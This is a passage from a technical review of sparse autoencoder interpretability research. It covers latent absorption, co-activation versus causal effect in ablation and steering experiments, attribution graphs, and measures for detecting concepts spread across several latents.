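Absorption could also explain some of the loss. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because Gemma 3's dictionaries, whose Matryoshka training reduces absorption, showed much the same trends as the others. This is only moderate evidence, since the comparison also changes the language model. A more direct test would check whether the decoder directions of the latents that appear with the adjective contain those of the latents that vanish, although composite latents would produce a similar result.

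The researchers also considered interference, in which added concepts happen to push the state away from a latent's encoder direction. They added random mixtures of decoder directions to the noun's state, scaled to the same length as the state. In Gemma, mixtures with positive weights caused losses of a similar size in some early and middle layers, but did not reproduce the rise with depth. The mixtures also disturbed the state heavily, since a perpendicular vector of equal length turns it by 45 degrees. The layer-by-layer comparison mixed 1,500 directions, far more than one adjective is likely to add.

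The most plausible explanation is that context changes the noun's state through attention, which switches latents near their thresholds on or off. Absorption probably adds to the loss, but these experiments can't show how much.

### Combinations the autoencoder has never seen

"Yellow shovel" is an ordinary phrase whose parts will often have appeared together in training text. New combinations could be harder because the encoder decides which latents fire in a single step. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, an encoder that only compares the input with each direction gives an absent feature a reading of 0.3 whenever the other is present at strength 1. Training can adjust the encoder for combinations in the training data, but perhaps not for others. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved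 that a one-step encoder of this kind can't always match the best sparse solution.

The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each input $x$:

$$\min_f\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-W_{dec}f\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The FISTA algorithm does this by repeatedly correcting all the activations together, so it can lower a false activation once another latent accounts for the input.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test. The task was to tell whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5, so a classifier that relied on the features that appeared with it in training would fail.

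With the true feature directions, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the directions as well, it reached about 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe. More training data didn't close the gap.

The paper's swap test suggests that this failure comes mainly from the dictionary rather than the encoder, because better inference can't do much with wrong decoder directions. The test kept each autoencoder's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation between recovered and true features generally stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary scored roughly 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. Tuning the sparsity penalty helped somewhat, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 in one case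 with 5,000 features, but using the true directions gave about 0.95.

At 5,000 features, FISTA couldn't learn good directions either. When ten of these features were present, a TopK autoencoder activated about ten latents, but only 3% of those matched a feature that was present. A ReLU autoencoder activated about 120, and fewer than 1% of those did. A co-activation graph of either dictionary would mostly join the wrong latents.

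The encoder does fail in the paper's smallest example, which has three features in two dimensions. The training data paired feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Even with an extra layer in the encoder, the autoencoder assigned every input that combined features 1 and 3 to a combination from training. Co-occurrence in the training data can therefore directly affect which latents fire later.

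None of this yet shows how often dictionaries for language models fail on new combinations. Barin Pacela and colleagues trained a FISTA dictionary of 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Simple classifiers using its activations averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. But those datasets don't withhold any known combination of concepts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does. Someone could build one by removing every passage that mentions both colours and tools from an autoencoder's training text, then checking whether its colour and tool latents both fire on "yellow shovel".

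## Intervention experiments: co-activation and causal effect

To find out what a model does with its latents, researchers ablate them or steer with them while the model runs. Rewording a prompt changes which latents fire, but it doesn't show how the model uses them. Some intervention experiments test whether a group of latents found by co-activation has a predictable effect on the output.

### Firing together, influencing each other, acting jointly

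A co-activation graph is direct evidence only that latents fire together. Two latents can do so even when neither influences the other and the effect of one does not depend on the other.

A shared cause can perfectly correlate two latents even if neither affects the other. Suppose a latent in layer 5 fires on the word "court", and latent A in layer 6 and latent B in layer 7 both respond to its direction. When the layer 5 latent fires at strength $u$, A fires at $2u$ and B at $3u$, so A and B have a correlation of 1. Ablating the layer 5 latent stops both from firing. But if A's decoder direction has no overlap with what B responds to, ablating A leaves B firing at $3u$.

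Two latents in the same dictionary can't influence each other in a single forward pass. The encoder computes both from the same layer's activations, and changing those activations affects only later layers. In the weekday cluster, for instance, the edge between the Friday latent and the hub can't mean that one activates the other.

Latents that fire together can still act jointly on the output. Let $y_{AB}$ be the output when both latents are active, $y_A$ when only A is left, $y_B$ when only B is left, and $y_0$ when both are ablated. The interaction is

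$$I = y_{AB}-y_A-y_B+y_0$$

and it links the joint effect of ablating both latents to the two separate effects:

$$y_{AB}-y_0=(y_{AB}-y_B)+(y_{AB}-y_A)-I$$

The table shows three rules that later layers could apply to the same two latents.

| Rule | Output with both / one / neither | Sum of separate ablation effects | Joint effect | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latents add | 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
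| Either latent is enough | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both latents are necessary | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A and B could have the same firing record in all three cases, so no co-activation count can distinguish them.

Attention heads in GPT-2 Small are a well-studied example of backup components. When the model must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence, some heads copy that name into the output, and other heads take over if researchers remove the first ones. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating the main and backup heads together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of the same number of heads, the effects were roughly additive.

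For larger groups, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects plus a correction for every pair, triple and larger subset. In the paper's example from the same task, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads thought to perform the task with outputs from another prompt lowered the model's score by about 4.7, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

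When several latents are all necessary, ablating them together has a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, as the last row of the table shows. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated latents three at a time in a model of gene data and measured 5,000 responses in other latents. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the latents are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once, but the result doesn't rule out such gates.

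### How much co-firing latents interact

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions between latents in three language models on six behaviours, such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest latents at one layer and token and removed random subsets of them, leaving everything else in the activation vector unchanged. They recorded the output for 384 subsets, fitted a prediction rule to 256 of these, and tested it on the rest.

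A rule that gave each latent one fixed effect ranked the unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair raised the correlation to 0.996. Because all 16 latents fire on the same token, these results are fairly direct evidence that latents can fire together and still affect the output almost independently.

We can also measure interactions by the share of variation in the output that the latents' separate effects can't explain. If either of two latents is enough to produce the full effect, this share is one third. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median was 2.2%. Replacing the 16 latents' contributions with random mixtures that had the same sum and spanned the same subspace raised the median to 12.0%. The share was lower for the latents than for the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

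This is useful evidence about whether dictionaries divide activations in a way that fits the model's computation. Both conditions used the same subspace and the same later layers, so the latents' own directions must fit that computation better than arbitrary mixtures do. However, random mixtures are a weak baseline. Absorption and hedging change directions in much more specific ways, and a dictionary with those faults would probably pass this test too.

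Interactions were much larger in steering experiments. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,400 questions from a difficult multiple-choice exam. Predictions based on each direction's separate effect had a rank correlation of only 0.587 with the measured results. Adding terms for pairs of directions raised the correlation to 0.779 but left 39% of the variation unexplained. Steering effects may interact more because steering pushes activations further from their usual values. In the removal experiments, halving the size of each change made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings.

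The study selected latents by strength, not from a co-activation graph, so it doesn't show whether latents in a tight cluster interact more than others.

Correlation also poorly predicts whether a latent affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating one latent. One used the slope of a regression of the output on the latent's activation across ordinary prompts. The other used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. When ablation had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, while the regression did so in only 17–35%.

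The regression scores worse than guessing, probably in part because it used only the last token. It predicts no change for a latent that never fires there, even if the latent matters earlier in the prompt. A more general problem is that an intervention can move the activation in a direction in which it doesn't vary on ordinary text, so ordinary text provides no data on how the output changes in that direction.

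### The semantic-modules study

Deng and colleagues tested whether groups of latents found by co-activation can control a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with three worked examples followed by an unfinished sentence. One prompt gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ended with "The capital city of China is". Each unfinished sentence combined a concept (here, China) with a relation (the capital).

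The first of three tasks asked for the capital, currency and main language of ten countries. The second asked for the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 English words, and the third asked for a synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalized form or first letter of eight verbs. The model answered every question correctly before any intervention.

In each layer, the researchers kept the latents that were among the five strongest on at least one token. They linked pairs of latents in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9, removed latents with a firing rate above 0.01, and split the rest into connected components. They then ablated each component and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually, two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest.

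Automatic labels were of limited help in interpreting these components. For example, none of the labels in the components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. For the country task, the researchers instead looked at the model's answers after ablation. Removing the China component changed the predicted capital from "Beijing" (97%) to other capitals, led by "Madrid" (39%). No single component was enough for the other two tasks, so the researchers combined several that seemed relevant.

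The steering experiments ablated the component for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified the component for a different one. The questions were new, with different wording and no worked examples. For a question about China's currency, steering towards Nigeria and capitals made "Abuja" the model's top answer, at 70%. The table gives the share of attempts that produced an accepted answer for the new target.

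| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Word translation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Verb transformations | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The verb averages combine very different results. Steering towards a first letter worked 81% of the time, but steering towards a synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads handle these broad relations, whereas naming a capital or translating a word depends on latents that promote particular words.

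The country results were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 0.93, 0.97 and 0.92. A translation test with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, succeeded only about 27% of the time. The method's success therefore seems to depend more on the kind of dictionary than on model size, although the two tests used different tasks.

The components for concepts and relations also lay at different depths. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while the components for country facts and target languages were mostly in the last quarter to half of the model.

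### Groups against single latents

For country facts, Deng and colleagues also steered with just one latent per concept or relation, choosing the one whose ablation changed the output most. This worked 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. Steering with full components succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often, which they take as evidence that the model distributes concepts across many latents.

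A simpler possible explanation is that a component can span nearly every layer, while a single latent affects only one. Dictionaries for successive layers often contain nearly the same latent, so part of a component may be one feature counted again at each layer. Changing that feature at ten layers could work better than changing it at one, even if the model represents China with a single direction. A fairer test would compare the component with a set of matching latents, one per layer.

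The specificity tests measured how well the model answered other questions while a component was ablated. Within a task, the researchers left out questions that matched the ablated concept and relation.

| Source of the ablated components | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Verbs | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

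The country components were quite specific. The verb components were not, since removing them caused more than a quarter of the questions about countries to fail. They probably include latents that help with many tasks, such as following the pattern of a prompt. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions without adding back the reconstruction error, but given the perfect scores, this evidently did little harm on these tasks.

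### What the correlations contribute

The word "China" appears only once in the prompt, so the correlation rule connects any two latents in adjacent layers that fire only on that word, whether they represent China, Asia or the fourth name in a list. Edges for relations have slightly more evidence because the worked examples repeat the relation, but they still depend on about four firings.

The worked examples do filter out some latents. A latent for countries in general fires on Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as well as China. In a 30-token prompt, a latent that fires equally on all four has a correlation of only 0.47 with one that fires on China alone, so no edge connects them. A country component is therefore roughly the set of uncommon latents that fire on one country's name but not on the others.

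This is a reasonable way to find latents for China, but a much simpler rule might work as well. A researcher could list the uncommon latents that fire on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, without computing any correlations. Until someone compares the two methods, it is hard to know how much the graph adds.

The researchers also chose components partly by their effects, favouring those that changed the output most. For verbs, they used the versions that steered best. They had first developed the method on countries alone, in an earlier version of the paper titled *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. The success rates were therefore measured on selected components and may not hold for co-firing groups in general.

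A few of the successes may also have occurred without any effect from the intervention, because some countries share the same correct answer. France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the accepted main language is English for Nigeria, the UK and the US. But only 12 of the 270 possible changes of country leave the correct answer unchanged, and none of the combined changes do.

The chosen latents must carry information about particular countries and relations that the model can use, because amplifying them can make it name the capital of a country the question never mentions. Selecting components that disrupt an answer when removed doesn't guarantee this effect. The two kinds of information also seem largely separable. If failures to change the country and the relation were independent, both changes would succeed together 89% of the time, and the observed rate was 90%. In translation,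 the expected rate is 74% and the observed rate was 64%, so the components there probably interfere with each other.

But the experiments measured effects on the output, not on neighbouring latents, so they don't show that latents joined by an edge influence each other. They also didn't compare a component's effect with the sum of its members' effects, which would show whether the latents act jointly.

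### Neurons grouped by influence

Researchers can also build a graph from influence in the first place. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this with ordinary neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron at the last token by

$$a=\left|h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|$$

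where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. The score estimates how much the neuron affects the prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and joined two neurons if they appeared together in these lists far more often than their separate frequencies predicted. The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into communities at six resolutions.

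The researchers tested each community on new prompts. They measured changes in the prediction with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. A community counted as necessary if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7. It counted as sufficient if the divergence was at most 0.2 when they removed every neuron in the same layers except the community and a few neurons that are nearly always important. They also checked that those layers mattered for the prediction.

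On 10.3% of the new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer. Many communities handle common phrases, while others handle closing brackets, copying names or addition. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons or on groups that the method missed. The method uses only the last token and assigns a neuron to just one community at each resolution.

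A smaller version of the experiment compared grouping by influence with grouping by activation. The table shows the share of test prompts covered by up to 10,000 communities.

| How neurons were scored | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone, three versions | 2.53–2.74% |
| Communities with shuffled members | 2.91% |

Communities based on activation alone did no better than shuffled ones, which is strong evidence against using raw co-activation to find groups of neurons with a shared effect. The evidence is weaker for latents, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the most active neurons may be much the same on many prompts. The tests also measure effects on the prediction, which favours a method that selects neurons by those effects.

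Ablating neurons one at a time can miss their combined effect. In one community, six neurons in six layers help the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". With the other neurons in those layers removed, the divergence was 0.06 when all six remained and 4.56 when none did. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The neurons partly substitute for each other, so a researcher who tested them individually would conclude that none mattered. But in another community, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

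### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs of influence between latents on individual prompts. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the model's state at one layer and help predict the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and later ones. An edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

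where $a_s$ is the activation of the first latent and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight that connects it to the second. The method holds attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. The edges into a latent then add up to its input before the threshold, so each edge states how much one latent contributes to another.

Intervention experiments can separate latents that a co-activation graph would treat alike. When the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one group of latents represents Jordan and another represents sport. Suppressing either group greatly weakens the answer "basketball" but affects the other group much less. Both groups contribute to the answer along mostly separate paths.

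The graphs describe a replacement for the original model, so they also need testing. Across 20 prompts, the influence between latents in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. This supports using the graphs to choose what to test. However, after a change, the replacement and the original diverged over several layers, and the method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions.

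TopK dictionaries create a further difficulty, because changing one latent can activate another that had just missed the cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* found that graphs predict later activations far better if they repeat the TopK selection after an intervention. In one test, however, the more accurate activations gave worse predictions of the model's behaviour.

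### Using co-activation to correct weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt. For a general map, researchers could use virtual weights, the part of the weights between latents that is the same on every prompt. A virtual weight $V_{ij}$ measures how well the direction written by latent $i$ matches the direction read by latent $j$. But millions of latents share a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated latents can have large virtual weights by accident. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, even some of the largest positive weights joined latents that never fired together.

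Co-activation statistics can remove many of these accidental connections. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by the average activation of the source latent, giving more importance to tokens where the target fires strongly:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{E[a_j a_i]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. A simpler version, ERA, averages $a_iV_{ij}$ over all tokens, counting it as zero when the target is inactive. In one example, a latent that promotes the names of games had many uninterpretable connections among its largest raw weights. Ranking by TWERA kept the interpretable connections and removed many of the others.

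A made-up example shows how the correction can also mislead. Suppose four source latents connect to the same target.

| Source latent | Raw weight | Average activation, weighted by the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires with the target | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Often fires with the target | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Very active and very common | 0.01 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Always silences the target | −5.00 | 0 | 0 |

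The first two results are what we want. But the common latent ranks highest despite its tiny weight, and the latent that silences the target disappears because the two never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A TWERA graph therefore can't show the strongest cases of inhibition, although these could explain why some latents fire together less often than chance would predict.

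*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) applies a similar correction to overlap between decoder directions, combining the similarity of two directions with how often and how strongly their latents fire together. Frequent weak co-activation and rare strong co-activation can give the same total, so the paper reports the parts separately.

Measuring the effect on the output avoids using co-activation as a proxy for influence. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures this effect in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight has almost no effect on the final prediction, and the little effect it has is harmful.

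Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. But nearly half of a random sample of weights had a helpful average effect, so a complete graph would still be very dense. The researchers regard ERA and TWERA as workable substitutes for their measure, which takes too much compute for large models. They suspect finding better units would now help more than improving the scores.

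### Can co-occurrence reveal how concepts combine?

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that co-occurrence can't show how a model combines concepts. "Fire" may appear with both "hearth" and "forest", but "fire" with "hearth" suggests warmth, while "fire" with "forest" suggests destruction. Claflin proposes that the model encodes these combinations separately from the concepts.

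To look for them, Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. This network had a linear part and a part for pairs of latents:

$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(v_i\odot v_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $v_i$ is a learned vector for that latent, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Together, the two parts reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but the pair part supplied only 4.5% of that improvement, or about 1% of the original error. The rest of the improvement came from linear corrections, which a larger dictionary might have learned.

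The pair part affected the model's predictions more in a version that trained everything together. On its own, it reduced one measure of prediction error by 8.6%, compared with 51.9% for the full system.

The behavioural evidence is weaker. Claflin changed the activation of one unit in the second network and measured the effect on formal and casual words with more or less emotional content. The effect on casual emotional words differed from what formality and emotion would predict separately (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked this unit from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same distinctions. The test also compares kinds of output words, so it doesn't establish that two latents interact inside the model.

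Latents with identical firing records can combine in different ways, so the basic argument holds, but co-occurrence can still narrow the search for combinations. Every term in the pair formula is zero unless both latents fire, so such a combination can occur only where they co-activate. If the model turns "fire" and "hearth" into a separate representation of warmth, a latent for warmth in a later layer may fire on the same text. Co-activation counts across layers could then suggest the combination, and ablating the two earlier latents separately and together would test it.

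## Detecting, auditing and steering concepts that span several latents

Researchers often detect a concept by finding a single latent whose label matches it and checking whether that latent fires. If training has spread the concept over several latents, this method misses some of its occurrences. To measure how many, researchers need text in which they already know where the concept occurs.

### The first-letter task

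Spelling is a convenient test case because every word has a known first letter. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, then asked for a word's first letter. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the model's activations at the word. They then searched public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's.

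Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on words with the right letter. Recall is the share of those words on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

No dictionary performed as well as the probes. Latents in dictionaries with a low L0 usually fired on the right words but missed many, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. That is well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for a middle layer, so the L0 that isolates spelling best may not suit other concepts. The best value also varied by letter.

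Latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary is an example of a latent that covers only part of a concept. It looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but at that F1 its recall could be as low as 0.68, so it could miss nearly a third of S words. It misses "short", for example, although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

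The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly as much of the S direction. Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating what remained of it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S content inside the "short" latent. This is absorption, and it reduces the number of active latents just as it did in the toy models.

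To measure how common this is, the researchers first allowed for ordinary splitting. For example, one dictionary has a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", and together they detect the letter well. The researchers let each letter have a group of latents, adding another only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. Then they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated no latent in the group. Such a word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect had a similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was clearly larger than the second-largest.

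Suppose the probe gets 500 words right, the group doesn't fire on 60 of them, and 40 of those 60 pass the test. The absorption rate is 40/500, or 8%, although the group misses 12% of the words. In the real dictionaries, the rate rose with width and sparsity. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed content. The metric also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

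### What later work found

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for autoencoders, extended the absorption measure to every layer and to absorption by several latents. The suite also scores partial absorption, as Chanin and colleagues note in *Feature Hedging*. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the current rule, which counts up to three absorbing latents with a similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe. That paper applies the test to families of concepts as well as letters.

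Matryoshka dictionaries had the best absorption scores of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) improved on those scores by retraining dictionaries around a core of 197 latents that had repeatedly proved useful. But at the lowest L0 values, the new latents were much harder to describe automatically.

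Latents can have low recall without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. But in ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the latents chosen for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. These dictionaries had no latent that represented the letter, so an auditor looking for absorbing latents would find none.

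"Absorption" can also refer to different failures. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the term when a dictionary keeps a shared direction for fruit but loses the separate latents for apples and pears, which is nearly the reverse of what happens to "short".

### Matching latents to human annotations

First letters are an unusually simple kind of concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) used photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes of birds or 80 kinds of object. Its dictionaries, with 128 to 4,096 latents, were for CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors.

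One-to-one matching gives each attribute the latent with the best F1. Many-to-one matching gives each attribute a small group of latents, usually at most three, which counts as active if any of them fires. It starts with a precise latent, even if that latent misses many images with the attribute. It then adds the latent that best matches the images the group still misses, and stops when another latent no longer raises the group's F1.

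Groups of latents consistently scored higher than single latents, but part of this advantage is automatic. When latents are selected by F1, the group starts from the best single latent and adds only latents that help, so its raw score can't be lower. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the score that the same procedure gets from an untrained autoencoder, and groups still scored higher. In one bird dictionary, half of the attributes used five latents or fewer even when the limit was 20. For the bird attributes, all the dictionaries scored well below a linear probe trained on the image vectors.

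Adding latents to the group step by step worked much better than simply taking the ten with the best individual scores. On the object photographs, with a Matryoshka dictionary of 2,048 latents, average F1 was 0.40 above the untrained baseline for the step-by-step method and 0.16 above it for the top ten. With 256 latents, the differences were 0.34 and 0.08. Latents that each match an attribute fairly well tend to find the same images, while their mistakes accumulate.

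Klotz and colleagues also tested the matches on photographs edited to change a single attribute. The largest dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. A good match can also mislead, as with one latent matched to "sports ball". The four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The latent had probably learned the setting in which balls appear, which is the same explanation as in the text case.

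The edits also switched groups on or off for unedited attributes, in 12% of cases for objects and 21% for birds. The researchers consider this drift low, but the rate for birds seems quite high for an audit that tracks many attributes at once.

### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

Another baseline is a dictionary built by people who know which concepts matter. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) builds one for GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed the ball to" with "Anna". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

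The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Anna" is the average activation on sentences with that answer minus the average on all sentences. To change the answer from Anna to Maria, an edit subtracts the Anna direction and adds the Maria direction. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does when the activation from a real sentence about Maria is inserted instead.

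The autoencoder version removes one latent and adds another. With ordinary L1 dictionaries, these edits worked markedly worse than the supervised ones, and allowing more latents per edit helped only slightly. TopK dictionaries came close to the supervised results, especially when the researchers chose the best latents for each edit regardless of their meaning.

This is fairly good evidence that swapping two latents can be enough, at least under favourable conditions. The successful dictionaries were trained on sentences from the task itself, and the TopK ones had just three active latents. Dictionaries trained on general text did worse. In a separate test on a small story-writing model, with TopK dictionaries trained on general stories, changing up to eight latents didn't reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit.

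In the same experiments, the L1 dictionaries showed an extreme case of splitting. They often divided a binary attribute, whether the answer comes first or second, among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no clear shared meaning, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. A researcher who labelled these latents one by one would be unlikely to recognise the attribute.

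### Probing with one latent or several

The gap between one latent and several is smaller on ordinary classification tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores for simple classifiers that use the best one or the best five latents from the same 65,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy rose from 0.763 with one latent to 0.800 with five on a collection of 113 datasets, and from 0.722 to 0.852 on an older set of five datasets. Both gains are much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

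The gain could have causes other than splitting or absorption. A classifier with five inputs is more flexible than one with a single input, and some of the tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, probably don't correspond to any one feature in the model.

A plain probe on the model's activations usually does better than either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 16 or 128 latents with Gemma 2 9B, using the same 113 datasets. More latents helped, but the latent probes beat ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers also added latent probes to a set of five standard methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose latent probes for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. Adding latent probes also didn't help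 on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

Unclear concepts only partly explain this gap. On the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, linear probes detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The activations therefore contained the information, but the latents didn't separate it cleanly.

### Steering with many latents

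*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares steering with groups of latents to steering with single directions found without a dictionary. One direction is the difference between average activations on good and bad examples, and the other comes from a linear probe. The tasks were handling knowledge conflicts, changing sentiment and reducing toxicity. The table gives success rates in percent. The results for latents use the best of four selection rules on each task, which somewhat favours the latents.

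| Direction | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Gemma: sentiment | Gemma: toxicity | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Llama: sentiment | Llama: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 |
| Mean difference | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Probe | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 |
| Latents | 59.8 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 80.8 |
| Latents with neighbours | 60.1 | 50.5 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 85.3 |

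Groups of latents did better than the plain directions on most tasks, although on Gemma's knowledge conflicts the mean difference was at least as good. The researchers tried groups of 100 to 1,500 latents but did not test single latents. Success rose quickly with group size, then levelled off or fell as weaker latents were added. The closest direct comparison between groups and single latents is the country experiment by Deng and colleagues, where full components did better than single latents but also acted on more layers.

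The method in the last row of the table tests whether some useful latents score too low for the usual selection rules to pick them. It adds lower-ranked latents whose directions resemble those of the top ones, and gives them less weight the less similar they are. Success rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection rule, but by less than two points in 19 of them. Splitting therefore seems to make the selection rules miss some useful latents, but not many very important ones.

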